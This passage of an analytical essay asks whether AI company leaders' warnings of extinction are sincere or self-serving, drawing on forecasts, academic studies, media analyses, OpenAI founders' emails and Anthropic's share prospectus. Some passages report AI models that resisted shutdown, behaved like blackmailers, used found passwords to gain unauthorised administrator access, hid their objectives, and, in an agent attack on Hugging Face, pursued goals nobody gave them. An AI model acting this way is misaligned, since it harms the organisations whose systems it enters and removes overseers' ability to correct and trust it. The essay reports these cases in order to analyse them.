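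Two cases are a small sample, and people remember them because they were dramatic. The writer Benjamin Todd made a broader check in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), which scored eighteen months of AI forecasts. The public and the "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting contests, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Company leaders did well, though they were slightly too optimistic about the speed of progress. The superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion in July. Todd also underestimated progress, despite being more bullish than most. He had predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end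 of 2026, and they reached 94 percent by September.

This weakens one part of the case against the warnings. Criti-hype, in Vinsel's sense, requires inflated claims about what a technology can do, and on this record the leaders inflated theirs only a little. Their accuracy is somewhat less impressive because they were forecasting their own work. A chief executive who says that models will do a certain thing by next year is partly announcing a plan, and has billions of dollars to carry it out.

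Leaders who predict AI's capabilities accurately could still be wrong that it will take control from people. That claim also depends on the rest of Bostrom's argument, about what aims such systems would acquire and whether anyone could stop them. GPT-2 and Mythos are not evidence for it, because the fear in both cases was mainly that people would misuse the model. The same leaders have also made optimistic forecasts based on the same expected progress. If a good record on capability proved Amodei right about the danger, it would also prove him right that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

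The Hugging Face attack bears more directly on the claim, since the agents pursued a goal nobody had given them. But it was small, and people investigated and dealt with it. Forecasters can build a track record on revenue and test scores, where results arrive every few months, but not on the loss of human control, which by definition would be lasting. Leaders can still name smaller events that should come first, as Amodei has done. He fears that within six to twelve months of his September essay, between March and September 2027, a swarm like OpenAI's could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

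## How academics frame the question, and what studies of the texts find

Academics also disagree about whether advanced AI would acquire dangerous aims and whether anyone could stop it. Most of them do not sell AI models, so the charge of salesmanship fits them less well than it fits a chief executive. But their reputations, grants, books and former employers also give them interests, which deserve the same scrutiny.

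### Three academic camps

The best-known scientists who warn about superintelligence are Hinton and Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. Hinton's argument is close to Bostrom's, but he stresses that copies of a digital system can pool what each has learned, which human brains cannot do. Bengio thinks the danger comes from agents, systems that pursue goals on their own, and wants to build AI that explains and predicts without acting. Their expertise does not settle the matter, since Yann LeCun, who shared the award, called the fear of a takeover ridiculous in 2023, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist.

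Hinton and Bengio both gain standing from having helped invent something that might decide humanity's fate. Hinton also worked for Google for ten years. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) note that Bengio became chair of one of the groups working on the European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In 2025 he founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to build the safer kind of system he favours. One of its first donors, Jaan Tallinn, was also an early investor in Anthropic. But a scientist who says his life's work may kill everyone damages his own legacy, and Hinton has said that part of him regrets that work.

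Gebru and Bender first ask who builds and owns AI. In their view, a language model strings together likely words and has no aims, so talk of what "the AI" wants hides the people who decide what it does. Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) in 2021, and its research philosophy describes how research should be done instead. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) quotes DAIR's principle that science should advance "based on community needs, not on market demands". DAIR also wants researchers to pay the people who take part in their studies, and it treats refusing to build a harmful system as a legitimate choice.

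Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres have traced both the pursuit and the fear of AGI to a group of overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism and longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in what people do now. This history may explain why such ideas took hold in Silicon Valley, but it cannot show that they are wrong.

Gebru has reason to resent the industry, since she lost her job at Google in 2020 in a dispute over the *Stochastic Parrots* paper. She says Google fired her, while Google said she resigned. DAIR depends on grants, Bender and Hanna have a book to sell, and Bender's reputation rests partly on the claim that language models do not understand what they write. Evidence that these models were becoming dangerously capable would be as awkward for her as evidence that they were harmless would be for Bengio.

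Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for their work at Princeton, take a third position in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Their "normal" technologies include electricity, which took decades to change almost everything. They separate three steps: researchers improve methods, companies turn the methods into useful products, and organisations change how they work to use them. The later steps are slow, especially where mistakes can kill people, so society has time to find and correct faults. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that time to make institutions more resilient. They oppose emergency measures such as confining powerful models to a few firms, which would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on those firms' security.

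Their disagreement with Bengio is largely about whether people have to adopt a capable system before it can affect the world. AI's rapid gains on mathematics tests in 2026 do not settle this, because they reflect progress in methods. The attack on Hugging Face is a better test, though a small one.

Narayanan and Kapoor also have a book, *AI Snake Oil* (2024), and a readership that came for scepticism. Their conclusions are useful to companies such as Nvidia, which can quote them to argue against emergency measures. That hardly shows that they write on Nvidia's behalf, and Bengio deserves the same presumption of independence when his warnings help Anthropic.

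### The scholarly case for alarm

Bengio and Hinton speak mostly to the public. To see how scholars argue about the risk among themselves, Bareis and colleagues read 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk, with at least two reviewers for each. Many of the papers define AI by its rivalry with people, and some assume, without explaining how, that better algorithms will eventually produce consciousness. Others make numerical predictions. One author concludes that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest, and another gave a 5 percent chance of human-level AI within a few years. Bareis and colleagues think such figures make speculation seem precise.

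The complaint about consciousness misses the main argument for alarm, which requires only that a system be capable and pursue an aim, as a chess program does without feeling anything. The reviewers' stronger point is that almost none of the papers discuss the chips, money, politics and companies on which AI depends. They name just one that examines the technology companies' own interests, and its author compares the corporate market to a superintelligence that already manipulates people. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that chips and research yield less and less for the same effort, so nobody should expect runaway growth in machine intelligence without extraordinary evidence. The faster progress of 2026 makes a slowdown look less likely than it did when he wrote, though it does not prove that growth will run away.

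The reviewers are less careful about the industry than about the papers. They say that the investor Marc Andreessen helped move the "AI X-risk agenda" to the centre of American policy, but he is among that agenda's fiercest opponents. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he wrote that slowing AI would lead to preventable deaths, which he called "a form of murder". Grouping him with Bengio makes it impossible to test whether warnings serve the industry, because anything the industry says then counts as a warning.

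### What two leaders' essays have in common

Other scholars study how company leaders' writing builds authority, without asking whether the leaders believe what they write. Many of these scholars use the term "sociotechnical imaginary", which Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim developed to describe how nations plan for technologies such as nuclear power. A sociotechnical imaginary is a shared vision of a desirable future that institutions promote in public until both the vision and the authority of those who are to bring it about seem natural.

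Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, applies the idea to Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, the two optimistic essays from autumn 2024. The method is close reading, and Barkett finds the same four moves in both:

- **The writer disclaims the role of prophet and then prophesies.** Amodei says he is put off by leaders who talk like prophets, and goes on to predict cures for most diseases and a doubled human lifespan.
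- **AI arrives as the next stage of history.** Altman moves from the Stone Age to the Intelligence Age in two sentences, and reduces decades of disputed research and investment to the words "deep learning worked".
- **The writer admits a risk and at once absorbs it into the good news.** Altman grants that the story will not be entirely positive, but adds that "the upside is so tremendous" that people must work out how to handle the risks.
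- **The company becomes indispensable without advertising itself.** Neither essay mentions competitors, revenue or investors, yet the future each describes needs somebody to build the technology.

Altman and Amodei run rival companies and had good reason to sound different, so Barkett infers that the pattern comes partly from their firms' shared position at the front of a field with few rules and enormous stakes. Barkett says of Amodei's contradictions, "This is not evidence of bad faith." Barkett accepts, as a partial explanation, the more cynical reading that talk of inevitability supports the share price while talk of curing disease placates regulators, but thinks that writing also shapes how the leaders see their own interests. Someone who keeps describing himself as a steward of humanity's future may come to want what a steward would want. If so, sincerity and self-interest are even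 harder to separate.

Still, two essays are weak evidence that the firms' position explains the similarities between them. Barkett acknowledges that imitation, coordination and market pressure may explain part of the similarity, and notes that no other firm is in quite the same position. The argument lacks a comparison with an essay from a firm in a different position. If the founder of a solar power company made the same four moves, they would be features of visionary essays in general, and we would learn little about AI from them.

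Later events allow a rough test of Barkett's analysis. Barkett observes that futures in which AI develops at a different pace do not appear in the essays. In September 2026 both men publicly asked for a different pace while their firms were still leading and lightly regulated, so the firms' position cannot have dictated that part of the rhetoric. The last move changed less, since both men's plans kept the companies at the centre.

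Barkett's two essays also contain little about danger. They show leaders playing down a risk to fit an optimistic story, which is the opposite of frightening people to sell them something.

### AGI as a useful fiction

In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) tries to explain hope and fear about AGI together. Ordinary hype about a product fades when the product disappoints, but "deep hype" concerns a technology that is supposed to transform civilisation at some undefined date, so people never have a clear occasion to be disappointed. Belsunces Gonçalves describes nine kinds of uncertainty that keep deep hype going. Four concern what AGI means, what it would be for, when it will come and how it would make money. The other five concern its consequences for government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics. Investors and executives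 fill these gaps with "sociotechnical fictions", imagined futures that people take seriously because they come from scientists and engineers.

The argument is strongest on vagueness. A narrowly defined product such as insulin either works or fails, and its backers will struggle to recover if it fails, but the backers of something that can mean almost anything can redefine it and carry on. Altman's loose use of "AGI" and "superintelligence" fits this well, as does his venture Worldcoin, a digital identity and payment scheme that he promoted as an answer to problems AI would create.

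Deep hype explains too much as a theory of the warnings, because it is difficult to think of a statement about AGI that would count against it. Predictions of paradise and of extinction both count as support for it, as do forecasts that AGI is near and that it is far away, and calls for regulation and attacks on regulation. Belsunces Gonçalves worked from "a series of statements and documents" without stating a rule for choosing them, so a reader cannot tell how many statements fail to fit. The paper also misdates the March 2023 pause letter, placing it six days after Altman's Senate testimony. The letter appeared almost eight weeks before the testimony, so people outside the leading labs had called for a halt before Altman addressed the senators.

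The theory also assumes that AGI is a fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible". Researchers disputed that in 2025, and by autumn 2026 Huang and Brockman were calling an existing model AGI. Both stood to gain from saying so, and the term's vagueness made the claim easier to make. But if a technology gets built, its makers' earlier promises about it were forecasts, even if those promises also raised money.

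### Manifestos from outside the labs

The people who use the most frightening language often have no product to sell. Oldenburg and Papyshev compared one manifesto from each of three groups: *The Problem* (2025) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction; Andreessen's manifesto; and DAIR's research philosophy. For each text, they asked what future it describes, who wins and loses, what part science plays, and how much people can still change.

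MIRI expects a misaligned superintelligence to wipe out humanity and wants a global "off switch" for its development. Andreessen expects abundance if governments don't interfere. DAIR expects AI to deepen inequality unless the people it affects gain power over it. Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three views are deterministic because each treats the future as fixed unless society adopts its proponent's remedy.

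That is a loose test for determinism. Nearly every political appeal takes the form "this will happen unless we act", which presupposes that people can act. The comparison is more useful as evidence about interests. MIRI's demand would shut down OpenAI's and Anthropic's most valuable work. Companies may still profit from the fear MIRI spreads, but they did not need to invent it, and encouraging it is risky for them.

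Oldenburg and Papyshev see similar assumptions in law. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, for example, set a threshold that treated the amount of computing used to train a model as a sign of danger. They acknowledge that they do not know whether such ideas reach policymakers through lobbying, the media or some other channel. Similarities between a manifesto and a law are therefore a reason to look for influence but do not prove it.

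### What the news reports, and whom it quotes

Most people hear about all this through journalists, and the British press already followed industry's lead on AI before ChatGPT. *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), from Oxford's Reuters Institute, analysed eight months of coverage in six outlets and found that nearly 60 percent of the articles concerned industry products, announcements or initiatives. Industry also supplied 33 percent of the sources, almost twice as many as universities, according to the institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*.

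*Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) found a higher figure at the New York Times, where 67 percent of the people quoted in articles on AI between January and March 2024 worked in commercial technology. The articles described industry employees as "AI experts" and a Berkeley professor as an "outside expert". The two percentages do not show a trend, because the studies covered different countries and counted differently. Reporters also naturally quote a business when they write about it. Still, company leaders can expect to find a journalist willing to print their warnings or reassurances.

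A separate question is how often articles about AI focus on extinction. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 42,853 English-language articles on AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used the language model GPT-4o to identify the 16,312 that reported harm and to sort the harms into categories. An article could fall into more than one category.

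| Harm reported | Share of articles reporting any harm |
|---|---|
| Societal (jobs, deception, elections) | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related (privacy, discrimination, copyright) | 32.9% |
| Cognitive (over-reliance, mental health, loss of human contact) | 14.2% |
| Unsafe content (abuse images, weapons instructions) | 8.3% |
| Existential (extinction, loss of control) | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

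Existential risk thus appeared in roughly 1,200 articles, less than 3 percent of those collected. Privacy and discrimination each appeared in nearly twice as many. If talk of extinction was meant to drive present harms out of the news, it mostly failed. Environmental harm is the exception, which gives some support to critics who complain that data centres go unmentioned. Outlets on the right mentioned existential risk more often than those on the left (9.1 against 6.8 percent) and environmental harm much less often. In a six-country study by the same team, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), right-leaning American outlets wrote most about criminals and other malicious users, while left-leaning ones wrote most about social, economic and environmental harm.

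These counts cannot show what journalists would have written if nobody had warned of extinction. They also give a paragraph on page twelve the same weight as a front-page story, and the team could not collect most articles behind paywalls. GPT-4o's labels matched those of human coders only moderately well, although the team kept only categories in which the model found at least 70 percent of the cases the coders had marked.

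An average over almost three years also hides the peaks. Pedersen (2024), in *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch*, looked at 55 articles touching on ChatGPT and education in Canada's Globe and Mail and in The Economist, up to May 2023. Fear, vulnerability or existential risk was a theme in 19 of them, though this theme includes much milder worries than extinction. Even in that period, 27 articles dwelt on how much the technology could do. In Sweden, *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) reports that coders labelled only 9 of 74 ChatGPT-era articles "risk", compared with 16 on ethics and 10 on regulation.

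Warning about AI also did not bring a leader much attention in 2025. The media-monitoring firm Carma examined 12,000 articles from that year for its report *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*. Altman received 33 percent of the coverage of AI leaders and Musk 27 percent. Huang, who told people not to worry, received 13 percent, and Amodei, who warned most consistently, received 4 percent. ChatGPT's popularity explains much of Altman's lead, and the count does not include the widely read resignation and essays of 2026.

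### When the same words mean different things

All these studies need a person or a model to judge what a text expresses. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (Batzdorfer and Santagiustina, 2026) tested how well a language model does this. In 2020 and 2021, the European Commission consulted the public on its planned AI law, and 348 respondents both wrote a free text and answered survey questions about their concerns. The researchers had a model score every text five times, on a scale from 0 to 5, for concern about safety, about rights and about explainability, meaning whether people can learn why a system decided as it did.

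The five sets of scores were almost identical, with agreement above 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But the safety score had almost no correlation (0.03) with how concerned the same respondents said they were in the survey. The correlation was 0.18 for rights and 0.10 for explainability. The model had, in effect, measured how much people wrote about a danger rather than how much they worried about it. A trade association, for example, may write pages about safety because the Commission asked about it.

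The mismatch also varied by type of respondent. Relative to the others, business associations sounded more worried in their texts than in their survey answers, by a full standard deviation, while public authorities sounded less worried. We would expect this if companies exaggerate danger when they address a regulator. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina mention Anthropic as a company that might gain by doing so, but as an illustration, not a finding. The data predate ChatGPT and include only 38 business associations. The researchers also decline to infer strategy, since professional habits or different readings of the questions could produce the same gap.

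The survey answers don't reveal the respondents' private opinions either, because the researchers took them from the same public portal as the texts. The study therefore compares two ways of addressing the Commission. Close reading has the same limit. Barkett can show that Amodei's essay makes a company like Anthropic look necessary, but Amodei could have written the same essay whether or not he believed it.

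## Private letters, court records and share prospectuses

Company leaders who write essays and people who answer public consultations know who will read them. A statement is better evidence of what its writer believes when the writer had less to gain by exaggerating or more to lose by lying.

Altman had no AI company or product to advertise when he called superhuman machine intelligence a threat to humanity's existence on his blog in 2015. He may still have wanted a reputation for foresight, and his beliefs may have changed after ten years of success.

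Customers and journalists do not read private letters, so the writers have less reason to protect a public image, though they often want something from the recipient. A company gives investors a share prospectus before selling them shares, and they can sue if it misleads them, so the company has a good reason not to invent things. But lawyers write much of the prospectus to protect the company rather than to record what its leaders think.

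### What OpenAI's founders wrote to each other

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman made many of the founders' emails public, and OpenAI published more in 2024. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects both sets. The first email dates from May 2015, when Altman ran Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups.

Altman told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would belong to the world through a nonprofit, pay its researchers as a start-up would and support all regulation. Seymour describes the same reasoning in the industry today. Altman held it, or at least used it, before he had a company to defend.

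In June he added that safety should be "a first-class requirement". In November he proposed bylaws under which any technology that might endanger humanity would need the board's consent before release, and he wanted the researchers' employment contracts to mention the rule. The rule was easy to propose when there was no technology to release, but it would be odd to put it in employment contracts if he regarded the danger as a story for the press.

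The most vivid danger in these emails is that the wrong people will control AI. "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress," Musk wrote in February 2016, and he feared its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". The Tech Emails Files, an online index of the trial exhibits, includes an email with these lines about DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis: "You are concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship. So do we." The founders evidently believed that AI would be immensely powerful. But fear of a rival's dictatorship differs from fear that the machines themselves will take control, and it is more convenient, because the remedy is to build the technology first.

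One exchange does deal with dangerous AI. On 2 January 2016 someone whose name is blacked out wrote to Musk that OpenAI's enthusiasm for giving its research away might increase the risk to the world. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues within minutes, and Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, answered within the hour. Sutskever argued that if AI improved very suddenly, in a "hard takeoff", and a safe system was harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough computers to build the unsafe one. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to its goal, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied, "Yup".

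Among the emails from 2015 and 2016, this one comes closest to the kind of document that exposed the tobacco companies, because the founders gave each other a reason for openness that they did not give the public. When Wired's fact checker asked in March whether OpenAI was giving away all its research, Brockman drafted a reply saying that this was the best approach in the short term, but that it might later be better to hold back a dangerous technology. He did not mention recruitment. So the founders were not fully candid about why they shared their research. But they were, if anything, franker about the danger in private than in public, which is the opposite of what the insincerity claim predicts. The function claim is still consistent with this evidence, because secrecy later became commercially valuable to OpenAI and safety gave it a respectable reason for keeping secrets.

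The founders also thought carefully about how to present themselves. Musk and Altman had discussed a public letter on regulating AI, and in June 2015 Altman suggested waiting until the new laboratory was under way, then releasing the letter with a message such as "now that we are doing this, I've been thinking a lot about" the constraints the world needs. He wrote this more than five months before the launch, so he was planning to present an old idea as a recent reflection. This small deception shows that he was willing to time a statement about safety for effect, though not that he thought the constraints unnecessary.

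Musk was blunter about the launch announcement in December: "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent." He and Altman each drafted an opening. Both men promised to benefit humanity and spread AI widely, and both admitted that the pay was low, but neither mentioned extinction or loss of control. Brockman had already told Musk that talking about humanity winning, rather than any one company, was "the best way to bootstrap ourselves into being a leading research institution". So when the founders wrote to recruit people, they chose a noble purpose over a frightening one. They also offered more money. DeepMind was preparing large counteroffers, and the day after the launch OpenAI raised each founding employee's salary by $100,000.

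### Whether Altman was writing for Musk

A suspicious reader might think that Altman began to talk of doom to win over Musk, who was rich, famous and already worried about AI. Altman certainly wanted Musk's help. In June 2015 he told Musk that even public support would help with recruiting, and in February 2016, according to the Tech Emails Files, he asked for $20 million a year for three years. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Musk eventually put in $38 million.

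Altman's blog does not refute this interpretation, because Musk could read a public blog as easily as an email. One commenter on *OpenAI Email Archives* had concluded from similar leaks that people at this level never discuss ethics rationally. Another replied that this was overstated, because Altman and Musk had both read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and had each met Bostrom at least once in 2015. Altman therefore had a source for his fears other than Musk, but someone who wanted to impress Musk would also have had good reason to read the book.

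The emails fit the theory less well. In his opening message, Altman offers one thought on whether AI can be stopped, then turns to Google, staffing and pay. He could have played on Musk's fears much more. His later conduct is stronger evidence against the theory. When he signed the extinction statement in 2023, Musk was founding a rival company and was no longer a likely donor. A wish to please Musk may have influenced Altman's 2015 emails, but it cannot explain that signature. The broader suspicion that Altman adapts his message to his audience is harder to dismiss, and his calmer tone between late 2023 and 2025 fits it.

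### The trial of 2026

Musk accused Altman and Brockman of turning OpenAI into a moneymaking business behind his back. After a three-week trial in Oakland, California, nine jurors took two hours on 18 May 2026 to decide that he had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. As Goldman (2026) pointed out in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, the jury never ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit purpose. The outcome is therefore not evidence of what the founders believed about that purpose or about the danger of AI.

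The testimony is more useful. According to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*, Altman admitted under cross-examination that he had "told the occasional lie", and five witnesses described him as dishonest. This is a reason to give little weight to his unsupported statements, but it does not show which of his statements were false. The same doubt applies to his alarm in early 2023 and to the reassurance that followed. Documents that other people wrote at the time, such as Sutskever's email, therefore matter more.

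In the published emails from May 2015 to September 2016, none of the founders dismisses the danger. Both sides had reasons to publish some emails and not others, so the selection could be badly misleading. But Musk's lawyers could use the court's power to demand documents, and a message in which Altman laughed at the danger would have helped them prove that he had deceived Musk. Their failure to produce one is better evidence than a company's assurance that none exists, though the founders also talked by telephone and in person, where they left no record.

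### How to read a risk factor

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public for the first time must file an S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of financial markets. The S-1 includes the prospectus, which lists "risk factors", or things that could hurt the business. Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) explains that the law requires this list, which informs investors and protects companies from liability.

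Lawyers over-warn in risk factors because the warnings protect the company. If the share price falls, shareholders may sue the company for hiding a danger, and the company can answer that it disclosed it. Adding another risk takes only a paragraph. But a person injured by the product can quote the same document in court, and so can a regulator who wants stricter rules. The lawyers therefore prefer to write about what "could" happen, under certain conditions, to the industry in general. They have less freedom in describing what has already happened, because American courts have let shareholders sue companies that described a past event as a mere possibility. A plain admission about the past is therefore better evidence than a frightening sentence about the future.

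Founders usually describe their plans more hopefully than their lawyers do. Reuters reports that Musk promoted AI data centres in orbit and settlements on the Moon and Mars, while his rocket company SpaceX warned investors that these plans relied on unproven technologies and might never be profitable.

### Anthropic's warning to investors

Anthropic's filing became public on 26 October 2026. In *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Ortutay (2026) of the Associated Press counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX, which also owns the chatbot Grok. In *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills (2026) compared word counts for Axios: 69,800 for Anthropic, 50,400 for the quantum-computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta.

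People have given these figures too much weight. Quantinuum used almost three-quarters as many words, and nobody accuses it of using warnings of catastrophe as marketing. Meta listed in 2012, as Facebook, so its filing comes from a different period. Much of what Anthropic disclosed is mundane, including its reliance on a few large customers, its difficulty securing enough computing power and the chance that key staff will leave.

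ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) printed the full sentence behind the headlines. Anthropic wrote that "concerns have been raised both within our organization" and by researchers, regulators and others that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The concerns apply to systems without appropriate safeguards, oversight and security, particularly those that people misuse or allow to act with great autonomy. Anthropic did not give a probability in that sentence or state that its management shares the concern.

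Founders are usually more hopeful than their lawyers, as Musk was, but Amodei, who has publicly put the chance of disaster at 25 percent, is gloomier than his. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible, and so played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. Six weeks earlier, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) had offered a parody in which the company's management considers the collapse of civilisation "an acceptable cost". The joke depends on management telling investors what it thinks, which it avoids doing in the real filing's sentence on existential risk.

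Anthropic's leaders used milder language about extinction in the document they wrote for investors than Amodei used in his essays. If they talked about extinction mainly to impress investors, one would expect the strongest language in that document. The difference is only weak evidence against the theory that they use fear to sell shares, because cautious lawyers would have toned down the document's sentence about extinction even if it helped sales.

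The State of AI, a news site, gives the sentence more weight. It argues that Anthropic gave up little by talking about existential risk for five years and set itself apart from competitors by doing so, whereas a risk factor is a legal statement of what management believes could go wrong. That is true of risk factors in general, but a company commits itself to very little when it reports other people's concerns.

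Anthropic's admissions about the past are better evidence. It told investors that AI models, including its own, had shown behaviour resembling blackmail and had tried to resist shutdown. It also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. One of them used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and looked at a person's private information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to escape oversight. These incidents don't prove that AI will take control from humanity, but Anthropic reported them as fact where a false description could land it in court, so it seems unlikely to have made them up to promote Claude.

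*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes another passage, in which the company admits that its models increasingly perform its research, "including our safety research", so a misaligned model could undermine that research or affect how Anthropic trains the next one. Some models have also become better at hiding their objectives, which may make alignment harder to measure. Anthropic also warned that the whole insurance industry might not have the capacity to cover a catastrophic accident. A company that only wanted to look powerful could have left out most of these specific problems.

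The filing also contains the best evidence for the other side. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed. In September, Amodei had given this same process as a reason to slow down. DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) quotes the campaigner Max Tegmark, who accused Anthropic of warning the public about the process while boasting to investors that it was the company's "competitive advantage".

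The two messages do contrast, though Anthropic published both. They are also compatible, because a company can think a race is dangerous and still expect to be ruined if it alone drops out. But investors and the public heard different parts of that position, as the function claim predicts. Share buyers learned that Anthropic must win at recursive self-improvement, and a month later readers of Amodei's second pacing essay learned that the law should stop the company from taking that process all the way.

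The filing also lists Anthropic's views on safety as a risk to its business. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the company's warning of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". In one example, President Trump said in February 2026 that he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow uses that included mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Nolan reports Anthropic's warning that the dispute could seriously damage its reputation however the court case ends. Anthropic accepted a real loss to limit what people do with AI, but this does not show how much it would give up to prevent superintelligence from escaping human control.

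### What SpaceX told its investors

SpaceX also filed a prospectus earlier in 2026, so its lawyers had to answer the same question about AI. The summary of the main risks in SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended version of that filing, covers changing AI laws, shortages of power and chips, strong competition and the difficulty of absorbing a young AI business, but it does not mention loss of human control. A longer passage on AI regulation lists deepfakes, bias, sycophancy and "AI deception" among the things that could bring fines and lawsuits. It describes Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode as risks to SpaceX's reputation, and mentions investigations into claims that people had used the company's products to make sexualised images of children.

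Musk signed the 2023 letter that warned of losing control of civilisation, and he backed Amodei's call for a slowdown. Yet the summary of SpaceX's prospectus, unlike Anthropic's, does not warn that AI could end the world. If American law forced every AI company to give investors that warning, SpaceX's summary would include it too, so Anthropic had more choice than its defenders sometimes imply. But SpaceX is largely a rocket and satellite business, and its shareholders worry more about failed rockets than about rogue AI. An OpenAI prospectus would make a better comparison, but the Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) describes Anthropic as the first major AI lab to list its shares, and Altman has indicated that OpenAI was unlikely to follow in 2026.

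SpaceX's list of risks is also closer to what Bender and Gebru ask people to talk about. It includes many present harms, which the company disclosed because regulators and courts were already acting on them.

### What the buyers' money shows

Investors had more than three weeks to read Anthropic's warnings before its initial public offering (IPO). The company had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to The Munich Eye's *Anthropic Closes Up 17% on Debut After Record $81.3 Billion IPO*. It sold 980 million at $83, according to DMNews, which cites the company's pricing notice to the SEC, and raised $81.3 billion. The previous record was the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, CBS News reports in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). On 19 November, the first day of trading, the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, 17 percent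 above the offer price, which valued Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion. American share indexes fell to seven-month lows that day, according to Stan (2026) in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*.

The share sale succeeded despite the warning, but this does not show that buyers disbelieved it, because an investor can believe in extinction and still buy. Suppose she puts the chance of it at *p*. If humanity survives, Anthropic's shares will pay her *V* and her best alternative investment will pay *A*. If it does not, both will pay nothing. She is then comparing (1 − *p*)*V* with (1 − *p*)*A*, and *p* does not affect which is larger because it reduces both by the same proportion. A high *p* may be a reason to spend the money now instead of investing it, but it is not a reason to prefer another company's shares. Buying Anthropic's shares also does not reduce her exposure to the danger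 or, if hers is one purchase among millions, noticeably increase it.

Smaller disasters do affect the choice. A serious accident, a ban or a lawsuit that no insurer will cover would hurt Anthropic's shareholders much more than a supermarket's. These risks, along with computing commitments that Mills puts at $750 billion, were the strongest reasons in the filing not to buy. Buyers evidently thought the likely profits outweighed them.

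We can't directly test whether talk of extinction made the shares more attractive, as Serazio suggests, because nobody can observe what investors would have paid for an Anthropic that had never mentioned it. There are also simpler explanations for the price. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, up 45 percent in three months, and calls that a disappointing quarter by the company's standards. National Public Radio's report, *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand* (Ruwitch, 2026), attributes the sum raised to strong demand for AI. Anthropic also gave investors an optimistic account of its technology's power. According to ABC News, it wrote that AI would transform the economy more than electricity or the internet had, and could bring cures for major diseases within reach. Someone could believe on those grounds that the company is worth $1.75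 trillion, without considering extinction.

The 17 percent rise is weaker evidence than the size of the sale. A first-day rise measures how far below investors' willingness to pay the banks set the offer price, and 17 percent is close to the long-run average for new American shares. Investors had known about the warning since October, and in substance since Amodei signed the extinction statement in 2023, so any value it added to Anthropic should already have been in the $83 offer price.

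The Associated Press has a more plausible version of the sales argument. Ortutay writes that AI's enormous risk, combined with its enormous potential, is in some ways Anthropic's main selling point, because the company courts business customers by emphasising how careful it is. That reputation is worth more if customers believe AI is dangerous. On this account, the warnings help sell Claude to businesses such as banks, and the revenue from those sales attracts shareholders. The share sale is consistent with this, but it does not show whether customers chose Claude because it seemed safe or because it wrote good code.

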